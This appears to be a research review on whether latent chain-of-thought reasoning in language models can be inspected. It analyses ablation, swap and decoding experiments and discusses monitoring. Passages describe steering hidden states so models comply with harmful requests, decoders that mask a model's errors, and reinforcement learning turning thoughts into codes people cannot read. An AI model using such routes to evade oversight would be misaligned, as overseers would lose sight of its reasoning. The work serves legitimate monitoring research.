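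The first intervention pushes a state along a chosen direction. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden vector $e$ the probability $P(e)$ that a request is harmful. They then looked for the smallest push that brings this probability below a threshold $P_0$:

$$\min_{\epsilon,\, v} |\epsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(e + \epsilon v) \le P_0, \quad \|v\| = 1$$

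If the model relies on the altered states, it should treat a harmful request as harmless and comply. GPT-4o judged whether the model complied. Altering the written steps worked in 50.0% of cases with Llama 3 and 57.9% with Llama 2, while altering the latent steps worked in 5.0% and 0%. The difference was small with Qwen 2.5, at 11.9% for written steps and 9.6% for latent steps. In a similar test, the goal was to make the models express a cheerful personality. With Qwen, altering the written steps raised the success rate from 8% to 93.75%, while altering the latent steps raised it only from 7.5% to 9.5%.

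These tests don't interfere equally with the latent and written steps. There are only five latent steps, while a written chain normally has many more tokens, so interfering with the written steps probably changed much more of what the model could attend to. A model can also refuse or sound cheerful without any reasoning.

In the second, more informative intervention, Zhang and colleagues took the steps a model had produced for one question and gave them to the model while it answered another. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

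| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after the swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with latent steps, before and after the swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

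Swapping written steps between questions lowered two of the models' accuracy to about 25%, the score for guessing among four options. These models may have copied the option named in the other question's reasoning. Swapping latent steps barely affected accuracy but changed up to 23.1% of the answers, so the latent states had some influence on the answers but apparently didn't help the models get them right.

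The training data makes this result less surprising. The model was trained on PrOntoQA, one of the datasets on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut's latent steps aren't needed. Such training does little to make the model store anything important in those steps, and MMLU questions are unlike the training data. The swap shows that a model trained this way doesn't use its latent states on MMLU, but a Coconut model trained on arithmetic could behave very differently.

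Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 on MMLU questions in which about 75% of the correct answers were option C. When the model got a question wrong, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 30% after training on unmodified data. For HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, they added a passage about the correct answer that didn't state the answer itself. A model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a passage, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

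The Coconut models learned the shortcuts, but an ordinary model might have learned them too. We can't tell from these experiments, because they compare biased with unbiased training data rather than latent with written reasoning on the same biased data. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first epoch, when the model still wrote all its steps, to nearly 100% from the second epoch, when latent steps were introduced. But by then the model had also had twice as much training on the shortcut.

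### Removing one latent step at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests individual steps by setting one of the six latent states to zero, letting the model recompute everything after it, and counting how often the final answer changes. On GSM8K, the rate was around 10–20% or higher for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and answers from stronger base models changed less often. Some steps, often those in the middle, mattered more than others.

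Part of the difference between the two tasks may arise because the rates include changes from one wrong answer to another. Such changes can happen easily on GSM8K, where an answer can be any number, whereas CommonsenseQA offers only five options.

A vector of zeros is also unlike any state the model normally produces, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared zeroing with five other interventions, including average states and random noise, on CODI with Llama. The overall pattern across steps was similar, so zeroing alone is less likely to have produced it. But all these interventions replace or blur a state, and none lets researchers predict what the new answer should be.

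One reason why removing a single step often has no effect is that information can go around it. To trace these routes, the researchers altered step $t$ and measured how the model's predictions changed when it had to answer from a later step $s$:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}) \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{altered } t}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell})\right)\right]$$

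Here $a_{<\ell}$ is the part of the correct answer that comes before token $\ell$, $L$ is the answer's length, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. When a model writes out its steps, each step mostly influences the next. Latent steps have many more long-range links, and in Coconut the early steps often affect the last one directly. These links make it harder to read latent states as an ordered argument. If step 2 affects step 6 directly, removing steps 3 to 5 one at a time could make each of them look unimportant, even if the model needs at least one of them.

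### Tasks and models both matter

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent steps matter more for arithmetic than for the other tasks they tested, as did *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. The difference held with the same base model and method, so the task must explain a good part of it. Arithmetic requires a model to compute intermediate results, whereas on the logic puzzles it can evidently reach the answer while reading the question.

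The effect also depends on the model. With GPT-2, Coconut needs 69.0% of its latent steps on GSM8K-Aug and loses 26.0 points when averages replace them, compared with 22.5% and 5.8 points with Llama. A stronger model can probably do more of the computation before its first latent step, so results from GPT-2 may not hold for large models. Large models can still depend on their latent states, though. CODI loses 25.0 points with the same Llama model, which suggests that the training method matters too.

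We can't tell which of these factors explains the results of Zhang and colleagues, because they used larger models and made no comparison with arithmetic. The obvious next experiment is to train one of the same models on GSM8K-Aug and then repeat their swap.

### Removing LSTR's features

LSTR should allow more precise experiments because researchers can switch off individual features without changing the rest of the latent state. At each latent step, Wang and colleagues removed the $N$ features with the strongest activations and measured the change in accuracy on GSM8K-Aug. For comparison, they removed $N$ active features at random. They ran both tests on CoLaR, a similar method without sparse features, by removing individual dimensions of the latent state instead.

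| Removed at each step | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTR, strongest features | −4.6 | −11.8 | −15.1 | −16.5 |
| LSTR, random active features | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| CoLaR, largest dimensions | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| CoLaR, random dimensions | +1.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

CoLaR's accuracy rose by as much as 2 points after some removals, so changes of that size are probably noise. The losses from removing LSTR's strongest features are much too large to be noise, so those features clearly affect the answers. Wang and colleagues are right that they do more than describe the computation.

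The experiment doesn't establish their further conclusion that CoLaR spreads its computation over more dimensions than LSTR does over features. Removing ten features takes out 7.8% of the 128 active at each step, while removing ten dimensions takes out only about 0.5% of the 2,048 in a dense state. The same share of CoLaR's state would be 160 dimensions. A dense model can also store information along any combination of dimensions, so there is no particular reason to expect anything important along a single one. A fairer test would remove the directions along which CoLaR's states vary most.

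Removing the strongest features also disturbs the latent state the most, because a feature's activation sets the size of its contribution. Random active features are mostly weaker, so removing them changes the state less. Wang and colleagues would have had a better control if they had scaled up this smaller disturbance to match, or pushed the state equally far in a random direction. If accuracy still fell much more without the strongest features, that would be good evidence that their particular directions matter.

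### Switching off a whole path

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off either the sparse features or the skip path in a model trained with both. They also trained versions that each lacked one of the two from the start. The table shows the results for blocks of two tokens.

| Version of LSTR | GSM8K-Aug | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Both paths | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| Sparse features switched off after training | 35.2% | – |
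| Trained without sparse features | 34.2% | 43.9% |
| Skip path switched off after training | 0.3% | – |
| Trained without skip path | 35.3% | 47.3% |

The model keeps almost nine tenths of its accuracy when every sparse feature is switched off, because it can solve most of the problems it gets right through the dense skip path and the cache. A person could therefore understand all 32,768 features and still not know how the model solves those problems.

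Removing the skip path from the finished model cuts accuracy to 0.3%, but a model trained without it from the start reaches 35.3%. The collapse must therefore come mainly from the rest of the model having been trained to use the skip path, so it is weak evidence that the features can't support reasoning by themselves. In any experiment that removes part of a finished model, a drop in accuracy may have the same cause.

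The version without a skip path deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It loses 4.9 points on GSM8K-Aug but only 1.1 on average, and it gains 2.3 on MultiArith. It also lacks the most obvious route around the features, though the cache remains as another. If inspection matters more than a few points of accuracy, this looks like the better model to study.

### Why removing ten features hurts more than removing all of them

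Removing the ten strongest features lowers accuracy by 16.5 points, but removing all 128 lowers it by only 5.0. If both figures come from the same model, accuracy must start to recover at some point as more than ten features are removed. Wang and colleagues don't explain this.

One possible explanation is that strong and weak features partly cancel each other out. A simple example shows how that could happen:

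```
correct next state (9, 0);  skip path gives (8, 0)
strongest feature adds (5, 0);  weaker features together add (-4, 0)
all features on: (9, 0), error 0
all features off: (8, 0), error 1
only the strongest off: (4, 0), error 5
```

The weaker features made sense only as corrections to the strongest one. Without it, they push the state in the wrong direction.

LSTR's training makes this plausible. One term in its loss trains the skip path to predict the whole target alone, so when all the features are off, the model continues from a state that resembles its training targets. Training does not prepare the model for a state that lacks only its ten strongest features. The model then uses this unusual state to compute the next one. On GSM8K-Aug this happens about 13 times per problem, so small errors can grow.

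There may also be a more mundane explanation. The paper doesn't report the starting accuracy for the feature experiment, which may have used a different block size or training run. It also doesn't make clear whether other features replaced the ones removed. If Wang and colleagues removed features before the Top-k rule picked 128, the rule would have picked ten weaker ones instead.

Two further tests could separate these explanations. The first would continue removing features past ten and record both the accuracy and the distance from the target state. If cancellation is responsible, the distance should rise and then fall. The second would set each removed feature to its average activation instead of zero, which would keep the state closer to the states the model was trained on. Without these tests, the 16.5-point loss is evidence that the strongest features influence the answer, but it can't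 be used to estimate how much reasoning passes through them.

### Early steps

Wang and colleagues also report that the steps LSTR needs most tend to come early. They found this pattern in chains of 4 to 35 latent steps, after balancing the sample so that no chain length dominated. They don't say what makes a step count as necessary, so it's hard to compare the result with those for Coconut and CODI, where the most important steps often came in the middle.

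Even if the model did equal amounts of work at every step, damaging an early step would usually do more harm because more steps follow it. A mistake at step 2 of 13 can affect eleven later steps, while a mistake at step 12 can affect only one. So an early peak doesn't have to mean that the important reasoning happens early. It would be stronger evidence of that if early disturbances still did more damage after accounting for the number of steps that follow.

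All of these LSTR experiments used grade-school maths. Wang and colleagues also tested the model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, where it scored 61.1% against 58.5% for CoLaR. They report no ablations on StrategyQA, so it is unclear whether LSTR's features matter on that task. The question matters because Coconut and CODI rely so little on latent steps outside arithmetic.

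### Predicting the new answer

Nearly all the experiments so far test only whether the answer changes. A stronger test is to edit a thought, state or feature and predict the new answer. For example, changing "30" to "50" in Carmen's problem should change the answer from 70 to 90.

Wang and colleagues give one example in which altering an early LSTR feature changes the later states and the final answer. They labeled the features by finding the words closest to each one, a method they call a weak guide to meaning, and they didn't predict the new answer beforehand. They present the example as an illustration and base their causal claim on the ablations.

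Controlled edits can also mislead. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed an early latent vector slightly while keeping its length the same. One edit turned it towards a direction associated with the correct answer, and the other moved it one small step in whatever direction made that answer more likely. The first changed 21.5% of the answers and the second 24.1%, while removing all the latent vectors changed 10.7%. So editing a latent vector can change the model's answer. But both edits targeted the answer itself rather than testing what follows from a reading such as "30", and a direction that raises the probability of 70 may have nothing to do with crosswords.

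Chang and colleagues also moved whole latent sequences from one problem to another. This changed only 2.5% of the answers, whereas moving a written chain changed 95.0%. They nevertheless claim that the latent sequence transfers a reasoning plan, because it scored 48.3% on a measure of direction, compared with 30.0% for written steps. If this measure is the share of cases in which the probabilities moved towards the other problem's answer, one would expect a score near 50% by chance.

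The closest result to the stronger test seems to come from Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, who studied CODI on short numerical sequences. Each step combines the previous result with a new input, and there is only one correct route to the answer. They built pairs of three-step problems that share the last input but have different results after the second step. In simplified form, with addition as the operation:

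```
problem A: result after step 2 is 12;  last input 5;  answer 17
problem B: result after step 2 is 20;  last input 5;  answer 25
put B's state into A;  predicted new answer 25
```

The experimenters replaced the model's internal state at one position in problem A with the state from the same position in problem B. Replacing the state at the marker that opens latent reasoning changed 90.1% of the answers to B's. The rate was 80.1% at the first latent step, 71.5% at the second, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth.

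This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the answers changed to the predicted value. But the swap replaces a whole vector, which may contain the earlier inputs as well as the result after step 2. The model could recompute the result from those inputs and still give B's answer. The highest rate also came at the opening marker, before the model had fed back any latent state, so it had apparently done much of the computation while reading the problem. These tasks are also very simple, and in the earlier test on twin word problems, CODI followed the other problem's reasoning in only 32% of pairs.

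The test would differ for each design meant to make latent reasoning inspectable. It is easiest with Thinking States, because an experimenter can rewrite the thought and let the model encode it. With SIM-CoT, the experimenter would have to adjust the first latent state until the decoder produced "10 × 3 = 50", then run the main model and check whether it answered 90. An edit of the same size that left the decoded text unchanged should leave the answer at 70. If the decoder produced 50 but the model still answered 70, the decoder would be reading something that the model doesn't use.

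For LSTR, someone would first have to find the features that represent 30, then replace them with those for 50 and account for any information about the number that the skip path carries. That requires knowing what the features mean, which the ablations don't show.

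## Experiments that read latent states as text

Ordinary latent states are often readable already, so a design intended to make them readable must improve on a fairly high baseline. Coconut and CODI are not trained for legibility, but when they solved an arithmetic problem correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could usually find the correct working in their latent states. They ran this analysis only on GSM8K-Aug because their early-stopping test had shown that the models hardly use latent steps on logic puzzles.

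### Looking for a known solution

Earlier researchers had mostly projected a few latent states onto the vocabulary and judged the results by eye. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated this with a backtracking search. It works backwards through a gold trace from the answer, looking for each number among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position. A step's inputs must appear before its result. The search ignores operators such as + and × because the projections rarely contain them.

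For Carmen's problem, Coconut on GPT-2 produced the following numbers, shown with their ranks. There are seven positions because the marker that opens latent reasoning also produces a vector.

```
position 1: 3 (2nd), 10 (3rd)      position 2: 30 (1st)
position 4: 5 (2nd), 8 (3rd)       position 5: 40 (1st)
position 6: 30 (2nd)               position 7: 70 (1st)
```

The last gold step is 30 + 40 = 70, so the search looks for 30 and 40 and finds both. The 40 requires an earlier 5 and 8, which are at position 4. The 30 requires an earlier 10 and 3, which are at position 1. Every number is in place, so the trace counts as found.

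Because many problems have more than one valid solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe added alternative traces from another dataset, for a median of five per problem. They also tried a looser rule that lets a step take its inputs from the question, since the model can attend to the question. The table shows how often the search found a gold trace when the model's answer was right.

| Rule | Coconut, GPT-2 | Other three models |
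|---|---|---|
| Any known trace, all numbers in the latent states | 65% | 8–17% |
| Any known trace, inputs may come from the question | 93% | 65–71% |

The other three models, Coconut on Llama and CODI on both base models, generally show the results of steps but not the numbers used to compute them. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. CODI's states give 60 yogurts at the first position and 15 packs at the third, and the search has to take the 2, 30, 4 and 5 from the question.

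When the models' answers were wrong, the search still found a gold trace 24% to 36% of the time under the looser rule. In one such case, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to work out how much she started with. Coconut correctly calculated 40 but then added it to 100 and answered 140. The correct answer, 60, was also among its top ten tokens but ranked lower.

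The gap between right and wrong answers is partly a product of the search. Before looking for any steps, the search checks whether the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. Right answers pass this check automatically, but only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers passed. Among those wrong answers, the search must have found a gold trace between 43% and 77% of the time, which overlaps with the rates for right answers. Finding the correct steps in a model's states is therefore weak evidence that the model followed them.

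To see how often the search would succeed by chance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave it five traces of the same length from other problems. It found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases, so ten tokens per position aren't enough to spell out any arbitrary solution. But numbers from an unrelated problem are easy to reject, so a harder control would use wrong solutions built from the same question, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 for Carmen.

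The rates also depend on how permissive the search is. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* applies a stricter test that requires every intermediate result to appear in order as the top-ranked token. The paper's own method includes a decoder that turns latent thoughts into text. It meets a similar standard on about half of the questions, more than any competing method.

The search finds longer solutions less often. Under the looser rule, the rate for Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, and the rate for CODI on GPT-2 fell from 85% to 20%. Longer traces have more numbers to miss, but this explains only part of the drop. A two-step trace has one intermediate result, while a five-step trace has four. If CODI showed each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, the search would find about 52% of the five-step traces rather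 than 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the models have trouble maintaining long chains of reasoning.

In other cases the search probably missed the model's working. One Coconut model added three numbers in a single step where the gold trace used two. In a problem about a watermelon harvest, the model's states contained "30" for 30%, while the gold trace had 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. But the search can't show that a model uses the working it contains, so the rates are a lower bound only on how often the working is present.

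The results may not carry over to other kinds of latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the states may be readable only because Coconut and CODI learned from gold traces, and that vocabulary projection may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found that projections from a recurrent-depth model became less meaningful as the depth increased.

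### Checking a reading without the gold trace

A new problem has no gold trace, so a monitor would need a method that works without one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose forward chaining, which assumes that the highest-ranked whole number at each position is the result of a step. The method then looks for every way to compute that number with basic arithmetic from numbers in the question, earlier results and the numbers at a nearby earlier position. Often several combinations fit. To choose between them, the method changes a number in the question, reruns the model and checks whether the result changes as the proposed step predicts.

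In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals ever given out, and the model has to find the total. CODI on Llama correctly answered 390. The top number at its third position was 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
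| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The three changes rule out 5 + 22 − 10. The method tests each candidate by changing only numbers that the candidate uses. The candidate 22 − 5 therefore had a different third test, which changed 22 to 21, and it passed all three tests. The next step, 22 + 17 = 39, also passed three tests, and the last, 39 × 10 = 390, passed two. Together, these steps form a complete solution.

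A step can fail a test even if the reading is right, because the model may make a mistake on the altered question or solve it in another way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore report results for different numbers of required passes. For Coconut on GPT-2, they verified a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% for all three. The 93% figure is too high, since even 5 + 22 − 10 passed one test.

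CODI's rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between the two base models, while Coconut's were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2. This fits the ablation results, where Coconut on Llama depended little on its latent states. It probably does much of its arithmetic outside the latent steps, so there is less to read in its latent states.

Verified traces were much rarer when the answer was wrong, by as much as 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skipped steps in these cases, which made it more likely to miscalculate. If so, users could treat a missing trace as a sign that an answer is unreliable. This is more useful in practice than the backtracking result because it doesn't require knowing the solution.

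The method works only on a narrow range of problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used it on 460 of the 1,319 test problems, because each number had to fit in one token and appear only once. Each step must also depend on something in the prompt that an experimenter can change with a predictable effect. Logic puzzles are difficult because each step's result is either "true" or "false", so many steps share the same result. A reading such as "the user won't check this" would be harder still, since no small change to the prompt has a predictable effect on it.

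Forward chaining changes the question without directly editing the latent states, so it can confirm that the 17 depends on Ali's and Izzy's medals, but not that the model used the 17 to reach 390. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and describe their traces as plausible hypotheses.

Other researchers have combined reading with interventions. In three-step problems, Cywiński and colleagues found the first two results in CODI's third and fifth latent states, then swapped activations to confirm that the model needed them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* reports a similar pattern for CODI on number sequences, where the first intermediate result became readable early in the latent steps and the second only at the closing marker. But in some runs only the final result was readable, without clear evidence of the one before it, so this kind of training does not guarantee legible intermediate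 steps.

Vocabulary projection could also read the wrong part of a state. According to *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, a latent state's influence on the answer is often concentrated in a few directions, and states with little influence hardly change from one step to the next. A number stored in the other directions would be readable and might well be correct, but it would not affect the answer.

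### Why Thinking States gets problems wrong

A Thinking States model writes its thoughts as text, so nobody has to search its states for numbers. Amos and colleagues read these thoughts to find out why their model scored 18 points below written CoT on maths. They found a recurring problem that they call state ambiguity. The model calculates while it reads, but in many word problems the question comes only in the last clause. By then the model may have worked out a sensible quantity that isn't the one asked for.

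In their example, Richard's building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The question is how many units on each floor are unoccupied.

| Position of the question | Thoughts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 15 × 8 = 120; 3/4 × 120 = 90; 120 − 90 = 30 | 30 |
| First | 0.75 × 8 = 6 | 2 |

When the question comes last, every equation the model writes is true, but its answer is the number of empty units in the whole building. It needed one more step, 30 ÷ 15 = 2. The model wrote 120 − 90 = 30 after reading the question, so it had the chance to correct its approach. Amos and colleagues think it would have to see similar corrections in training to learn that extra step. A monitor that checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error.

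Amos and colleagues tested their explanation by rerunning every problem the model had answered incorrectly, with the question also placed at the start. Accuracy on the full test set rose from 42.22% to 48.65%, although the model had never trained on that format. The change fixed about one in nine errors and closed about a third of the gap with written CoT.

The gain is hard to attribute entirely to state ambiguity. The rerun covered only the problems the model had got wrong, so the score could only go up. It would have missed any problems that the model had solved but might fail in the new format. A second attempt with almost any change to the wording would probably also fix a few errors by luck. Rerunning the same problems with a different sentence repeated at the start would show how many errors are fixed this way.

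Written CoT failed on about 12% of the problems that Thinking States solved. In one of these problems, both models correctly calculated a bakery's June income as $7,200. The CoT model then multiplied it by 6 for no apparent reason, while Thinking States stopped at $7,200.

Readable thoughts made this error analysis easier. The researchers read the model's work, formed a theory about its mistakes and tested it by changing the input. With Coconut, they would first have had to reconstruct the thoughts from projections.

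It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is how far the thoughts reflect what produced the answer. In the building example, the last thought and the answer are both 30. The answer may have come from the thought, but the same misunderstanding in the model's hidden states could also have produced both separately. Cases where the thoughts are right and the answer is wrong, or the reverse, would be the most informative, but examples chosen because the thoughts explain the error will tend to leave them out. Counting these mismatches across the whole test set would be a start, and editing the thoughts would be the next step.

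### Decoders that write out the steps

A trained decoder like SIM-CoT's can produce whole equations, including the operators and decimals that vocabulary projection tends to miss. But there is little evidence that its text is accurate. Wei et al. show a few worked examples, all of which the model answered correctly. They measured the model's accuracy on three datasets unlike its training data, but they don't report how accurate the decoder's text was on them. They also report no tests of the decoder when the model answers incorrectly or a latent state has been altered.

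SIM-CoT's decoder may be unreliable when the main model is wrong, which is when a monitor most needs the text. The decoder's training target is always the gold step, even on problems that the main model gets wrong. If the model is heading for 140 in Bailey's problem, the decoder still gets a lower loss for writing 100 − 40 = 60. Training therefore teaches the decoder to describe what the model should have done, as far as the latent state allows.

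The decoder also learns which steps are common. If it has to choose between two possible steps, $A$ and $B$, an ideal decoder combines the evidence in the latent state $z$ with how often each step occurred in training:

$$\frac{P(A \mid z)}{P(B \mid z)} = \frac{P(z \mid A)}{P(z \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Let $A$ be "30 + 40 = 70" and $B$ be "30 + 40 = 90". Suppose the model has mistakenly calculated 90, and its state is ten times as likely under $B$ as under $A$. If true equations of this kind were a thousand times as common in training as false ones, the odds are 1/10 × 1,000, or 100 to 1, in favour of $A$. The decoder therefore writes the correct equation, which hides the model's mistake. A stronger decoder predicts more accurately what normally comes next, so it can write a more convincing step from less information.

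Something like this may have happened with LOTUS-aux on the problem about Carla's download, where the decoded total differed from the model's answer. But both were wrong, so the decoder had not simply recovered the right solution.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* that a separate decoder risks detaching the explanation from the reasoning, so they train one model to both reason and explain. Their model, SELR, first solves the problem in latent steps. It then receives those latent thoughts again, with an instruction to write out the reasoning they contain. At this stage it can't see the question or any image that came with it, so anything specific to the problem has to come from the latent thoughts.

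That removes one way of inventing an explanation, but others remain. SELR answers and explains with the same weights but in separate computations, and the model can fill in missing arithmetic while it explains. One version writes the whole chain from all the latent thoughts at once. If a late thought contains the answer, the model could work back from it to plausible earlier steps. In the image version, a single latent thought stands for a passage that is often several sentences long, and much of the wording probably comes from the model's general knowledge of language.

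A decoder's answers need some independent check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes one for an ordinary chat model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. The researchers then asked a decoder that reads the model's activations whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the time the decoder mentioned legal liability. The separate list of concepts that their encoder had found in the activations supported this answer. This agreement is stronger evidence than the decoder's answer alone, although two readings of the same activations can agree for the wrong reasons, especially if the encoder and decoder were trained together.

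*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) studies models that reason by running the same layers repeatedly. Their intermediate states can also be turned into text, but the paper treats that text as a readout and the sequence of states as the cause of the answer. The same caution applies to SIM-CoT. Its decoder could be tested on states from another problem, average states and random vectors. If it kept writing sensible equations, much of its text would have to come from the decoder's own training.

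### What reinforcement learning could change

All the models whose states these researchers read were trained on gold text. Amos and colleagues propose reinforcement learning for Thinking States but haven't yet tried it, so the concern that it would make the thoughts less readable is inferred from how reinforcement learning works.

In its simplest form, the model attempts a problem several times, and training adjusts the probability of each thought according to the final answer:

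$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\sum_i \nabla \log P(Z_i)\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward that training tries to increase, and $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline $b$ is the average reward across the attempts, and $Z_i$ is the thought written after chunk $i$. The formula has no term that compares a thought with a gold thought. Suppose the model makes four attempts at Carmen's problem and gets three right, so that $b$ is 0.75:

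```
first thought "10 × 3 = 30", answer 70: +0.25
first thought "10 × 3 = 30", answer 90: -0.75
first thought "10 3",        answer 70: +0.25
no first thought,            answer 70: +0.25
```

In this small sample, the proper equation becomes less likely, while the fragment and the empty thought become more likely. Over many attempts, these chance effects would average out, but the equation would keep an advantage only if it made right answers more likely. Thinking States can also get the 30 through its cache, so the equation may be unnecessary.

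Even when the model needs the thought, the reward encourages it to preserve the information but not the wording. If the Compression Block continues to train, the model could replace "10 × 3 = 30" with a code that works just as well but that people can't read. Keeping the loss on gold thoughts or penalizing large departures from the supervised model would counteract this, but either would also hold the model closer to the human-written traces that Amos and colleagues want it to move beyond.

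The risk may be greater for SIM-CoT, because drift would be harder to notice. A person reading Thinking States' thoughts would see that they had turned into fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder plays no part in producing the answer, so reinforcement learning on answers would change the latent states but not the decoder. Because the decoder learned to write only well-formed equations, it would probably keep writing them even after they no longer matched the latent states. Retraining it on gold steps would restore a good match with the gold text but would not show whether the model still reasons through those steps.

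Readings can also become less faithful without reinforcement learning. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) follows latent reasoning models through training and reports that their answers stop responding to counterfactual changes once the reasoning becomes fully latent. This fits Coconut's curriculum, whose final stage removes the last pressure to encode intermediate results. As possible remedies, the paper tests supervising the latent positions directly and continuing to replay earlier examples that still contain written steps. It also makes a good case for checking a model at every stage of training.

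Written reasoning also has problems with faithfulness. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with up to nine billion parameters. They compared each model's sparse features when it answered directly and when it wrote a CoT first, using only cases where the two answers agreed. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

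Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing random features had almost none. But the amount of overlap predicted the size of the effect poorly. Cases with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with a baseline of 50%. In a case study, some features that mattered for the answer represented concepts that the written text didn't always mention. Some shared features may represent the answer itself, in which case removing them would lower its probability whatever the reasoning had been. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* therefore provides stronger evidence that similarity doesn't establish faithfulness than it does about how faithful written CoT is. Similarly, a match between a latent state and a gold step doesn't establish that the latent state is faithful.

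Dilgren and Wiegreffe reply that text doesn't have to be fully faithful to be useful. Written chains of thought sometimes misrepresent a model's reasoning, but they have still helped researchers catch reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. Dilgren and Wiegreffe hope decoded latent traces will help monitors in the same way.

This is a reasonable argument, provided that the text changes when something goes wrong. Forward chaining has some support here, since it verified far fewer traces for wrong answers than for right ones. SIM-CoT's decoder has no comparable evidence, and its training pushes it to write correct steps whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Comparing the decoder's text on problems the model solved with its text on problems the model failed would show whether a monitor could learn anything from it. The important cases are those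 where the decoded steps lead to the right answer but the model gives a different one.

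## Evidence on what the sparse features mean

LSTR has no decoder to write out its steps, so its features are informative only once someone has worked out what they mean. As evidence of their meaning, Wang and colleagues present one problem with labeled features and one edit to a feature, and they now consider the question open. Studies of ordinary reasoning models support their caution, since they found that features that seem to represent reasoning often respond to particular words.

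### One problem and one edit

Wang and colleagues label each feature with the tokens whose embeddings are closest to its direction. In their example from GSM8K-Aug, the strongest features at early steps have labels such as "10", "/" and "2", and those at later steps have labels such as "15". These labels would fit a problem about 10 of one thing and half as many of another, since 10 / 2 = 5 and 10 + 5 = 15.

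The training method probably explains much of why the labels look like a record of the calculation. Wang and colleagues say this pattern emerged without explicit symbolic supervision, but the features have to help build training targets made from the embeddings of the gold trace. Some of them should therefore point towards numbers and operators, and they should become active in roughly the order of the written solution. The example is also no easier to read than the one from CoLaR, whose dense states showed both steps of the spoon problem.

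A pattern like this can also appear in models that don't work the way it suggests. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* compares Coconut and CODI with control models that lack the recurrence or the training curriculum. Readable arithmetic also appeared in the controls, and it didn't always affect what the models did.

A label alone is also weak evidence that a feature means something, because every feature has a closest token among the roughly 128,000 in Llama's vocabulary. If the token embeddings pointed in random directions, even a random feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with its closest token, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity should therefore be well above 0.1 before the label is treated as meaningful.

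The labels also describe only a feature's effect, not what activates it. A feature labeled "/" adds something like a division sign to the next latent state, but the label doesn't show whether the feature became active because the problem contains the word "half" or because an operator usually comes next at that point in an equation.

For the edit, Wang and colleagues chose a feature that they associate with multiplication and that was highly active at an early step. They increased its activation and let the model continue. At first the model still activated similar features for quantities, but its later steps changed and its answer was wrong.

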